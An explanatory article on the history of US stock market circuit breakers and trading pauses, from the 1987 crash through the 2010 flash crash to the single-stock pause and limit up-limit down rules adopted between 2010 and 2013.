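# Trading Pauses and Price Limits in US Stock Markets after the 2010 Flash Crash

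## How US stock trading works and how it was halted before 2010

Trading pauses and price limits stop or restrict trading in shares when prices move very fast. US stock markets have two sets of these rules, and both apply to every trading venue at the same time. The limit up-limit down plan forbids trades in a single stock outside a moving range of prices and, if the price stays at the edge of that range, stops trading in the stock for about five minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls by a set percentage in one day (7%, 13% or 20% since 2013). Both took their present form after May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what traders call the flash crash.

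The market-wide circuit breaker dates from 1988. In its early form, it halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an average of 30 large stocks, fell by a set number of points. Before 2020, it halted trading on only one day.

### Order books and liquidity

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which people have offered to buy and sell and the number of shares at each price. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will take is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose buyers are bidding for 200 shares at $49.99, 500 at $49.95 and 300 at $49.50. An investor who sells 1,000 shares at whatever price is available uses up all three bids, and the last 300 shares sell for $49.50. If the next bid is $45, the next seller gets $45, even though nothing about the company has changed.

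The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, defined liquidity as the ability to trade quickly and in large volume without much effect on the price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same stock all day and earn the spread between the two prices. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in the 1980s, each stock had one such dealer, called a specialist, who accepted a duty to keep trading orderly. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, now do most of the market making, generally with weaker duties or none. A market maker that cannot tell why a price is falling has good reason to widen its spread or stop trading, so liquidity tends to dry up just when sellers need it.

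### Many venues for the same stock

Every stock has a primary listing exchange, usually the NYSE or Nasdaq, but it may trade on other exchanges too. More than a dozen exchanges compete for orders, both with each other and with off-exchange venues. Those venues include dark pools, which hide the orders in their books, and wholesalers, which are dealers that fill small investors' orders themselves. The consolidated data feed combines quotes and trades from all these places so that a broker can find the best price. Exchanges also sell their own feeds, which are faster and more detailed. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, found that in a market-wide halt the consolidated feed carries almost no new information, while these private feeds keep showing orders as they arrive.

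The consolidated feed also carries the messages that halt trading across the market. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared together, describes the process. The index company calculates the S&P 500 every second. The feed's operator compares it with the previous day's close and sends out a message once the fall is large enough. Each primary listing exchange then sends a halt message for every one of its stocks, and the feed passes these on to everyone else. This stops trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. The options exchanges' rules require them to halt trading too.

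During a stop, the listing exchange accepts orders but doesn't match them, so its order book collects buy orders priced above sell orders. It then holds a reopening auction, which matches the collected orders at a single price. Connault gives the example of a large technology fund in March 2020. Just before its auction, the best bid was $205 and the best ask was $187, and about 25,000 shares on each side could trade at $193.

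Two kinds of product link the individual stocks. An exchange-traded product (ETP) is usually a fund that follows a basket of stocks and trades like a stock itself. It has its own order book, so its price can differ from the value of the basket, and market makers normally profit by closing the gap. An index future is a contract whose value follows an index, which lets a trader buy or sell the whole market in one transaction. The main S&P 500 future, the E-Mini, trades on the Chicago exchange CME. When futures are cheap relative to stocks, index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the stocks, so a fall in futures prices in Chicago also lowers stock prices in New York. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stocks, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the futures. CME does not take the consolidated feed. When a market-wide halt begins, its staff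 learn of it on a conference call and halt futures trading manually.

### Why nobody slows down alone

When prices fall fast, most traders might well prefer a few minutes to find out what is happening, but a trader who pauses alone is at a disadvantage. If the fall continues, a fund that waits will sell at a lower price than those that sold first. A market maker that withdraws avoids losses, but it gives up trades to rivals and leaves fewer orders in the book for everyone else.

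If one exchange stops trading in a stock while the others carry on, it loses orders and fees, and the price keeps falling elsewhere. The halt may even make the fall worse, because the remaining sellers must use order books with fewer bids. A pause gives traders time only if it covers every venue where the stock trades. It probably has to cover close substitutes as well, since a trader who cannot sell 500 stocks can sell a future on them. An exchange that is the only venue for a contract, as CME is for the E-Mini, can pause that contract without losing the trading to a competitor, though the selling may still move into funds or stocks.

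### October 1987

In the crash of 1987, the Dow fell 31% over the four trading days ending October 19. US stocks lost about $1 trillion, although only 3% of all shares changed hands. On October 19 the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

President Reagan appointed a commission under the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the 1987 crash. The commission, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which pension funds and other investors tried to limit their losses by selling automatically as prices fell. They sold mostly futures, and arbitrageurs spread the selling to stocks. The lower prices triggered more automatic selling, and other traders who expected this sold ahead of it. Each portfolio insurer had assumed that it could sell quickly. The task force called this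 an "illusion of liquidity" because the market could absorb one such seller but not all of them at once.

October 20 was the more dangerous day. Trading in many stocks stopped and started as specialists ran out of buyers. The Chicago options exchange suspended index options at 11:45 a.m. because too few of the underlying stocks were open. CME stopped its futures at 12:15 p.m. amid a rumour that the NYSE was about to close. False rumours also spread that clearinghouses had failed. A clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that both will get what they are owed. The rumours made banks wary of lending to anyone who might depend on one.

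After futures trading stopped in Chicago, the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes, since many portfolio insurers could sell only futures and the low futures price no longer frightened buyers. When the futures reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. So an uncoordinated stop can relieve selling pressure on the market that stays open. But nobody had planned this one, and traders who held stocks against futures suddenly lost half of their hedge.

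The Brady report, produced by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, based its case for circuit breakers on the October 1987 crash. It argued that markets under enough pressure stop anyway, because bids run out, computers fail or lenders become afraid to lend. Regulators therefore had to choose between halts that everyone knew of in advance and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as the report put it in a passage quoted in the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). Because stocks, options and futures were economically one market, the planned halts had to apply to all three. The report also recommended that a single agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, settle questions that affected more than one of them.

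### The rules of 1988

The exchanges were slow to coordinate with one another. Six days after the report, the NYSE asked its members not to use its automated order system for index arbitrage on days when the Dow had moved 75 points. It soon lowered the threshold to 50 points, and in April it made the request a rule. The trade publication WatersTechnology complained in *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination* that exchanges were still making decisions without regard to the related markets.

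The NYSE's rule is a fair example of how little a restraint at one exchange achieves. Overdahl and McMillan, whose study the President's Working Group on Financial Markets reviewed, found that a later version cut index arbitrage by as much as two thirds. But stocks and futures stayed linked, and their prices just took longer to come into line. Other researchers found that the rule reduced price swings only slightly. The Working Group's staff saw no strong case for keeping the rule in that form and thought it might add costs and artificially separate the two markets.

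In July 1988 the NYSE and CME proposed a joint halt. The Los Angeles Times, in *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* (1988), reported that their package of reforms had general support but that the halt drew many objections. That October the SEC and the CFTC approved common rules as a pilot. Trading in stocks, options and index futures would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The regulators said they wanted to give investors time to learn of a severe fall and respond to it, and markets time to check for trouble in the financial system. They said they did not mean to keep prices from reaching new levels.

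Setting the triggers in points was a mistake, because a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. In 1988, 250 and 400 points represented falls of 12% and 19%. Officials had expected to review the triggers every quarter, but the triggers had not changed by July 1996, when they represented falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges then halved the length of the halts, and early in 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4% and 8.5%, but prices kept rising.

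### October 27, 1997

On Monday, October 27, 1997, after a week of turmoil in Asian markets, US stocks fell through the morning at an unremarkable pace. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger for a trading halt, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the trigger at 2:36 p.m., 4.54% below Friday's close. The SEC counted 11 earlier days since 1945 with a percentage fall that large.

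Hardly anyone needed the 30-minute halt. SEC staff interviewed the twelve most active brokers and three large fund groups and found that most had simply waited. None reported a shortage of cash or panic among its customers, and few orders had piled up. When trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., 90% of the S&P 500 stocks listed on the NYSE were open within seven minutes, half the time an ordinary morning opening had taken four days earlier.

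Then prices fell much faster than before. SEC economists measured the average decline in S&P 500 stocks over each stretch of the day:

| Period on October 27, 1997 | Fall per minute | Average trading cost (effective spread, NYSE stocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents a share |
| 1:03 p.m. to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% | 12.9 cents a share |
| 3:06 p.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% | 18.1 cents a share |

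At 3:30 p.m. the Dow's loss reached the 550-point trigger for a one-hour halt. Only half an hour of the trading day was left, so the market closed early, with the Dow down 7.18%.

Most traders told the SEC that during the first halt they already expected a second and knew it would end the day's trading. Some customers asked for their sales to go through quickly after the reopening, while buyers held back. At least one firm moved its hedging from stocks to futures, which cost less to sell. From about 3:10 p.m. the futures dropped 15 points in eight minutes, and stocks soon followed. This matches the usual account of a magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up the selling that triggers it.

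The SEC's staff thought a magnet effect was plausible for the second halt but did not conclude more than that. The steepest one-minute falls came around 3:12 and 3:24 p.m., and the decline slowed just before the trigger, when a magnet effect should be strongest. Volatility was already rising for other reasons. Firms that sold by computer model said that they had not built the halts into their models and had no time to do so that afternoon, so any rush to sell probably came from people. Data from one afternoon are not enough to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the bad news.

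The damage from the early close is easier to identify. Many firms rely on the last minutes of the day to close out positions and on the closing price to value them. One firm lost more than $1 million on an option it could not close out properly, and traders thought losses could have been severe had many options expired that day. The next morning the Dow fell another 2.6%, but it recovered and finished the day up 4.7%.

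### Wider triggers

The Brady report had justified planned halts as a substitute for chaotic ones. But the SEC found that trading on October 27 was orderly until the close, although spreads had widened, and it saw no sign that any market was about to stop on its own. By the report's reasoning, trading should have halted only after a much larger fall. Regulators and most of the senators who considered the matter in January 1998 also wanted markets to stay open, or to reopen in time for a normal close, whenever possible.

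New rules took effect in April 1998. They set the triggers as percentages of the Dow, and the NYSE converted those percentages into points each quarter. The rules also made the length of a halt depend on the time of day.

| Fall in the Dow | Time of the fall | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
| 10% | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 2:30 p.m. or later | None |
| 20% | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two hours |
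| 20% | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
| 20% | 2:00 p.m. or later | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Any time | Rest of the day |

The change dealt with the faults of 1997, but regulators had only seen circuit breakers halt trading too early. The SEC's staff admitted that the 1997 fall had not been large enough to show how they would work in a real crisis. The new rules also did not cover a single stock that collapsed while the index held up, or a very fast fall of less than 10%. On May 6, 2010, the Dow was down about 9% at around 2:45 p.m. This was short of the 10% fall needed for the first trigger, which in any case applied only before 2:30 p.m.

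## The crash of May 6, 2010 and the five-second pause in futures trading

The fall that brought the Dow so close to that trigger lasted minutes, and so did most of the recovery. The fall briefly wiped out more than $1 trillion of share value, according to InvestmentNews' *Waddell & Reed* (2010). Prices fell first in the E-Mini, the S&P 500 future that trades in Chicago. E-Mini prices began to recover after a five-second pause in trading, while many individual stocks and funds in New York were still collapsing. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the sequence in a joint report of September 30, 2010, and most later arguments about the crash start from their account. All times are New York time.

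### A large sale in a thinning market

Well before the crash, investors were worried about Greece's debts and the outcome of an election in Britain. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, according to an SEC chronology, and by 2:30 it was down about 2.5%.

Buyers of E-Minis had been withdrawing since the morning. The SEC official Gregg Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, gave figures for the whole order book:

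| Time on May 6 | E-Mini contracts that buyers were bidding for |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 15,000 |
| About 2:45 p.m. | About 1,000 |

Little of this showed on traders' screens. CME published only the ten price levels on each side of the last trade, and the number of orders closest to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon. The spread also stayed narrow until about 2:45, even as prices fell.

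At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The joint report did not name the firm, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The firm used an execution algorithm, a program that breaks a large order into many small ones. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price and no minimum time for the sale. Citing the joint report, the trade publication FOW noted in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that the firm had made a sale of similar or larger size within the previous year. That sale, for which the firm placed some of the orders by hand, took five hours, while the sale on May 6 took about 20 minutes.

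Traders often tie their rate of selling to volume, assuming that a busy market has plenty of buyers. On May 6, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts to one another. Suppose an investor sells 1,000 contracts to a trading firm, and the contracts change hands five more times before a pension fund buys them to keep. That makes seven trades and a volume of 7,000 contracts, so the program, which sells 9% of volume, sells another 630. If the pension fund had bought the same 1,000 contracts to keep directly from the investor, volume would have been 1,000 and the program would have sold 90.

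High-frequency traders were among the first to buy what the fund manager sold, and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. They seldom hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 in total, so they soon had to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund manager's program. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume, and the program sped up in response. The E-Mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold stocks and shares in SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, so prices in New York also fell about 3%.

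The E-Mini then fell fastest, losing another 1.7% in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts in that time, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. The remaining bids in the E-Mini order book totaled $58 million, compared with about $6 billion that morning. The E-Mini had lost 5% and SPY 6% in four and a half minutes.

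### The five-second stop

At 2:45:28 an automatic check at CME, known as Stop Logic, halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME built it to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. An investor who owns something worth $100 may place a stop-loss order at $95. If the price falls to $95, the investor's holding is put up for sale at whatever price is available. If there are few buy orders, that sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next investor's stop-loss order, and that second sale pushes the price down further.

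CME's computers test whether the latest trade would set off stop-loss orders that carry the price beyond a fixed range. For the E-Mini in 2010, the range was six index points either way, a little over half a percent. If the price would leave the range, the exchange stops matching orders for 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The same kind of auction that opens each trading day then sets a new price, and normal trading resumes, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*.

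Stop Logic checks how far the next few trades would move the price, whereas the market-wide circuit breaker measures how far prices have already fallen since the previous day. Stop Logic did not halt trading until the E-Mini had lost more than 50 points that afternoon, presumably because the price had fallen in small steps and the order book had always held enough bids to absorb the next batch of stop-loss orders.

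Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose, and SPY followed. The fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half its total, and it sold the other 40,000 into the rising market by 2:51. By 3:08 the E-Mini was almost back to its price before the plunge.

### Why single stocks kept falling

In the next few minutes, the share price of Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the Dow, plunged and rebounded. It was down 23% on the day in one minute and 36% in the next, when investors traded almost 500,000 shares. Five minutes later it had risen by more than 25%. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have met the selling, and he found it hard to understand why nobody in the market had supplied it.

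SEC teams spent that summer asking market makers, brokers and funds what they had done. Most firms talked about their own trading systems rather than the conflicts between exchanges' rules that the staff had expected to hear about. These systems had limits on losses, on the size of positions and on how fast a price could move. When a limit was reached, the system stopped trading, and a person had to decide whether to restart it. Traders could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. Several assumed there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

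They also had reason to stay out because their trades might be cancelled. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, those made at prices far from the prevailing one, but on May 6 nobody knew what cutoff the exchanges would use. A firm might buy a stock at $20 that had traded at $60 a few minutes before, and sell the shares at $50 during the rebound. If the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe shares it did not have and would need to buy them at the recovered price. The cancellation rule protects investors who sell at extremely low prices, but it also discouraged buying that might have kept prices from falling so far.

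Some firms widened their spreads, others quoted for fewer stocks, and some stopped bidding. Firms that switched to manual trading could keep up with only a handful of securities. Wholesalers passed many small investors' orders on to the exchanges, where those orders competed for the few bids left. According to Berman's figures, 17 high-frequency firms did 40% to 50% of all stock trading by value that day, about their usual share, but their activity dropped considerably after 2:45.

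Some market makers had to show a bid and an ask at all times. Those that did not want to trade could meet this duty with placeholder prices, called stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent and an ask of $100,000. They assumed that no order would ever reach these quotes, but after 2:45 many did. Orders to sell at any price, including small investors' stop-loss orders, traded against the highest remaining bid, which in some stocks and funds was a stub quote of one cent. Orders to buy at any price reached the $100,000 asks in the same way.

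Exchange-traded products were the worst affected, making up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A market maker in a fund normally values the fund's stocks and hedges by trading those stocks or close substitutes. Once the stock prices themselves looked doubtful, it could do neither with confidence. Funds that track bonds mostly avoided such steep falls, which fits this explanation.

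### One exchange slowed down alone

Investigators first suspected the exchanges, with some reason. The NYSE had limits called liquidity replenishment points. When a stock's price moved too far too fast, the exchange temporarily switched from immediate automatic trading to a slow mode so that more buyers could arrive. No other exchange did this, so a broker who did not want to wait could send the order to a rival exchange, where the stock was still trading at full speed but there might be few bids.

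Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, said that differences between exchanges' rules had made the crash worse, Euromoney's *FX comment* reported. But the preliminary findings recorded disagreement among people in the market about the slow mode. Some thought it drove orders to thinner order books and deepened the fall. Others thought it had worked as intended on the NYSE itself, where new bids had time to gather and absorb some of the selling.

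A second conflict concerned NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most ETPs. Brokers and exchanges must normally respect a better price on a rival exchange, but an exchange may ignore a rival that repeatedly takes more than one second to respond. Two exchanges declared this "self-help" against Arca shortly before 2:40 and stopped sending orders there just before ETP prices collapsed.

The interviews weakened both theories. Firms that had withdrawn told the SEC that neither the NYSE's slow mode nor the trouble at Arca had hindered them, since they sent orders directly to each exchange with their own software. Many did notice the number of stocks in slow mode and took it as another sign of danger. The interviews are good evidence about why professional market makers left, but they tell us less about the orders that remained, many of which came from small investors whose brokers chose the exchange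 for them. They do not rule out that some of those orders went to an exchange with fewer orders on its book because the NYSE had slowed down.

Berman blamed a broader lack of coordination. Most firms had their own version of a trading pause, which took effect at different times and in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium where half of the spectators are standing and half are sitting, so that many cannot see. A firm that stopped to check its data acted sensibly, and one firm's absence would hardly have mattered. But each firm that left made the order book thinner and prices more volatile, which pushed the remaining firms closer to their own limits.

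### Cancelled trades and the halt that never came

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors traded about 2 billion shares, worth $56 billion. More than 98% of those shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But about one security in seven fell at least 10% below its 2:40 price, and some fell to a cent.

After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An investor who had sold a $100 stock for $39 got the shares back, but a sale at $41 stood, leaving the seller with a loss of $59 a share. Traders complained that the process was opaque and that they had not known the threshold in advance.

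The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading on May 6. At its low the Dow was down 9.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, short of the 10% trigger, which had lapsed for the day at 2:30 anyway. A rule based on the Dow was also a poor guide to individual stocks, since the average was already recovering while hundreds of securities were still falling.

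### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied doing anything unusual. In a statement that CNNMoney (2010) printed, the firm called itself a "bona fide hedger" and said that it often traded index futures to protect its funds. It added that more than 250 firms had traded E-Minis during the sell-off.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, defended the seller on the day after the joint report appeared. Its main points were these:

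- The 75,000 contracts came to 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and to less than 9% of volume while the sale was under way.
- In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales.
- The seller made more than half of its sales while prices were rising.

None of these figures contradicts the regulators' account. But CME's percentages are shares of total volume, which counts a contract again each time one high-frequency trader passes it to another. The joint report also counted investors' net purchases and sales, leaving out intermediaries. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling sold about 80,000 contracts net, and those who were buying bought about 50,000. The fund manager alone had sold 35,000, which was more than the entire gap of 30,000. By this measure its sale was not small, though prices might still have fallen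 without it, because other people would have traded differently too.

The timing is a better argument for CME, since a seller with under 5% of sales during the worst minutes looks like a minor participant. Berman answered that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread through the E-Mini market. His explanation is plausible and fits the joint report's account of 2:41 to 2:44, when high-frequency traders and others were selling alongside the fund manager. But it is difficult to test, because a delayed effect could occur even if the seller's trades didn't match the price movements.

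Some people in the trading industry were unconvinced, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The data company Nanex argued that the seller had only placed orders that waited for buyers, and none that would trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later studied the seller's orders and found that about half were meant to trade immediately. They also argued that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash, which would have cut the futures off from buyers in the stock market.

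#### High-frequency traders

The most detailed study of who traded what is by Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC and had access to its records. They used every E-Mini transaction from May 3 to May 6, including the accounts on both sides. They classified accounts that traded often but kept returning to a small holding as intermediaries, and called the most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. An account that qualified on any of the three earlier days kept its label on May 6, so that unusual behaviour during the crash would not remove it from the group.

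They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. The pattern for High Frequency Traders was the same during the crash as on the three days before, but the pattern for Market Makers changed. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund manager wanted to sell, so they could pass such a sale along but not absorb it.

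Kirilenko and colleagues also found that on ordinary days High Frequency Traders tended to buy just before prices rose and took a large share of the last contracts on offer at each price. This means they were quick to trade against quotes that slower firms had not yet updated. A market in which such firms do much of the trading may look liquid but have little capacity to hold what investors sell.

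The finding that these traders did not change their behaviour means they neither started the crash nor suddenly left the futures market. They could still have made it worse, because selling contracts within minutes of buying them, though harmless when other buyers are waiting, may do a great deal of damage when there are none. The study is also not fully independent support for the joint report, because the regulators' staff used an early version of it in their account of the E-Mini.

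#### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, whom the joint report had not mentioned, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. His program kept four to six large sell orders in the book, a few price levels above the best ask, and moved them whenever the price moved. To other traders it looked as if many people were waiting to sell, but the orders were almost never close enough to trade. The CFTC alleged that on May 6 he ran the program for more than two hours before the plunge, with orders worth close to $200 million, and that this contributed to the imbalance in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement.

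His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The CFTC alleged that he used the program on more than 400 days between 2010 and 2015, and no comparable crash happened on the other days. He had also switched it off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. It's quite possible that false sell orders discouraged some buyers from bidding that afternoon and left fewer orders in the book.

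Each proposed cause had also been present on days without a crash. Waddell & Reed had made a similar sale before, high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves every day, and the news from Greece had been bad for weeks. The evidence best fits a fast sale, made without regard to price, when there were already few bids. It is uncertain how much worse Sarao or the high-frequency traders made the crash.

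### How much one five-second pause can prove

CME credited its pause with the rally that followed. The regulators' staff similarly said the episode demonstrated that a pause can give traders time to reassess and let an orderly market return. A single five-second pause is limited evidence for either conclusion. Rules for pausing single stocks followed within weeks.

The timing supports CME's account, since the E-Mini reached its low at the moment of the pause and rose soon after the pause ended. The pause could also plausibly have helped by letting potential buyers see that the price had stopped moving and place bids without the risk that it would fall past them in the same second. The auction then brought those bids together. The fund manager kept selling after the pause, so the price must have recovered because buyers came in, not because the fund manager stopped selling.

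The low price may have brought buyers back. The E-Mini had fallen 5% in a few minutes with no news to explain it, so investors who noticed had a reason to buy with or without a pause. Stop Logic also halts trading only when the price is about to fall sharply through a nearly empty order book. Such falls often reverse by themselves, so a rebound would often follow a pause even if the pause had no effect. One case is not enough to tell whether the pause or the low price brought buyers back.

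Single stocks, which had no common pause, offer a comparison. They also recovered, most of them by 3:00 p.m., so a pause was not necessary for a rebound. But some of them fell much further first. The E-Mini fell about 5%, while Procter & Gamble fell by a third and some funds fell to a cent. This suggests that the pause may have helped mainly by limiting the fall. The comparison is very rough, because the E-Mini is one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world and has a single order book, while trading in each stock was spread over many venues.

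The joint report's case for pauses rested on May 6 alone. A better test would compare what happened after the other times the check stopped trading with what happened after equally steep falls that just missed the threshold. The check stopped E-Mini trading several times during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008, when, according to CFTC and SEC staff, market conditions were similar.

The pause did not restore normal trading conditions. Spreads soon narrowed, but there were still far fewer bids and offers near the current price than before, according to the futures industry association FIA. The pause also did not protect the stock market, where prices kept falling for several minutes after futures prices began to rise. No exchange could halt all trading in a stock the way CME could halt all trading in the E-Mini.

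A committee of outside experts advising the two regulators concluded in February 2011 that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short if major news were moving the market, as FOW reported in *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A computer can send new bids within five seconds, but the stock traders who switched off their systems that afternoon wanted to know whether the prices were real, which takes a person minutes to find out.

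## How rival exchanges were bound to common pauses, 2010 to 2013

Pausing a stock the way CME paused the E-Mini requires more than a dozen competing exchanges, along with the dark pools and wholesalers, to stop trading it at the same moment. The SEC has the power to make them stop, and after the flash crash it used that power mainly by having the exchanges write common rules for themselves.

### Exchanges as businesses and regulators

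A US exchange is a business that competes for orders. It is also a self-regulatory organization, meaning it writes rules for its member brokers and disciplines those who break them. FINRA does the same for brokers generally, including those that run dark pools. An exchange must file any rule change with the SEC, which normally asks for public comments and then approves or rejects it.

The SEC can get rival exchanges to pause trading together by approving the same rule at every exchange on the same day. Both the single-stock circuit breaker of 2010 and the market-wide circuit breaker rest on such parallel rules. The limit up-limit down plan is instead a joint plan, a single document that all the exchanges sign. In Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, Congress told the SEC to link the separate stock markets into a national system. The section allows the SEC to "authorize or require"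 self-regulatory organizations to act jointly. Without that authority, an agreement among competitors to stop trading at the same moment might well look like collusion.

Under SEC Rule 608, the exchanges file a plan, and the SEC may approve it only after finding that it serves the public interest, investor protection or the other aims of the Act. Each exchange must then follow the plan and make its members follow it.

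Thirteen exchanges and FINRA signed the limit up-limit down plan, according to the SEC's order approving it, *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis* (2012). Each had to adopt a rule requiring its members to comply, so the plan also covers brokers that run dark pools, even though they did not sign it. A new exchange joins by signing, as 24X National Exchange later did, according to the SEC's list of plan documents. An exchange needs the SEC's approval to withdraw, and the SEC expected to give it only to one that had stopped trading the stocks the plan covers, so an exchange cannot drop out during a sell-off to take its rivals' orders.

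The exchanges kept control of the details. Each party to the plan has one vote on the committee that runs it. An amendment needs every party's signature and the SEC's approval, although a proposal with two-thirds support can go to the SEC even if the other parties don't support it. Brokers and investors sit on an advisory committee that can comment but not vote, and the exchanges can meet without it. One commenter thought the SEC should write the rule itself, but the SEC answered that a plan was just as suitable because the exchanges knew the trading systems. It accepted the exchanges' judgment on most disputed details for a trial period.

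That arrangement lets competitors design a rule that affects their own business. Another commenter objected that the primary listing exchange would control the reopening for the first five minutes after a pause, which might give it an advantage over its rivals. The SEC replied only that the existing rule worked this way. That does not answer the objection, though a reopening auction needs a single venue to collect all the orders.

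### Why the venue enforces the limit

The plan requires every trading venue to have written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside the price bands. A trader who enters an order to sell far below the lower band doesn't break any rule, but the venue doesn't carry out the trade at that price.

A price band applied by trading venues is far easier to enforce than a duty on traders to hold back. To enforce such a duty, a regulator would have to watch thousands of firms and judge whether each had sold too fast, usually long after the event. A venue's computers already check the price of every order before matching it, so applying the band takes only one more comparison. Traders also don't lose out to rivals by waiting, since nobody else can sell below the band either.

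The rule requires a venue to have "reasonably designed" procedures, so a venue whose software fails once has probably not broken the rule for that reason alone.

### Pauses for single stocks

Mary Schapiro described the first measure to a Senate subcommittee on May 20, 2010, two weeks after the crash. The SEC (2010) approved it on June 10 and expected the exchanges to begin the next day. If a stock's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, its primary listing exchange would pause trading for five minutes, and every other venue would have to stop too, which the NYSE's slow mode had not required. Schapiro stressed that the rule paused a stock uniformly "across all venues", in a statement printed in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Stock Circuit Breaker Rules after May 6 Market Collapse* (2010).

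An auction reopened the stock. If buy and sell orders were too far out of balance after five minutes, the listing exchange could extend the pause. After ten minutes, other venues could resume trading even if the listing exchange had not, so a technical failure at one exchange could not keep a stock closed all day. The rule applied to rises as well as falls, but not in the first 15 or last 25 minutes of the trading day.

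The SEC extended the rule in stages:

| Date of approval | Securities added |
|---|---|
| June 10, 2010 | Stocks in the S&P 500 |
| September 10, 2010 | Stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and certain ETPs |
| June 23, 2011 | Nearly all other listed stocks and funds |

For the first three months, the trading pauses did not cover exchange-traded products (ETPs), which had fallen furthest on May 6. On June 30, the SEC (2010) published the proposal to add them.

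This first version was weak because a single trade could set off a pause. Suppose a stock is trading at $50 and a faulty order sells 100 shares at $44. The price has fallen 12%, so all trading in the stock stops for five minutes, even if nothing has happened to the company and plenty of people would pay $49.90. The pause also comes too late for the seller, who has already sold at $44 and must hope that the exchange cancels the trade. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a paper by two SEC economists (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), reports that erroneous trades set off pauses throughout the trial. The price bands that replaced the rule from April 2013 are meant to prevent such trades.

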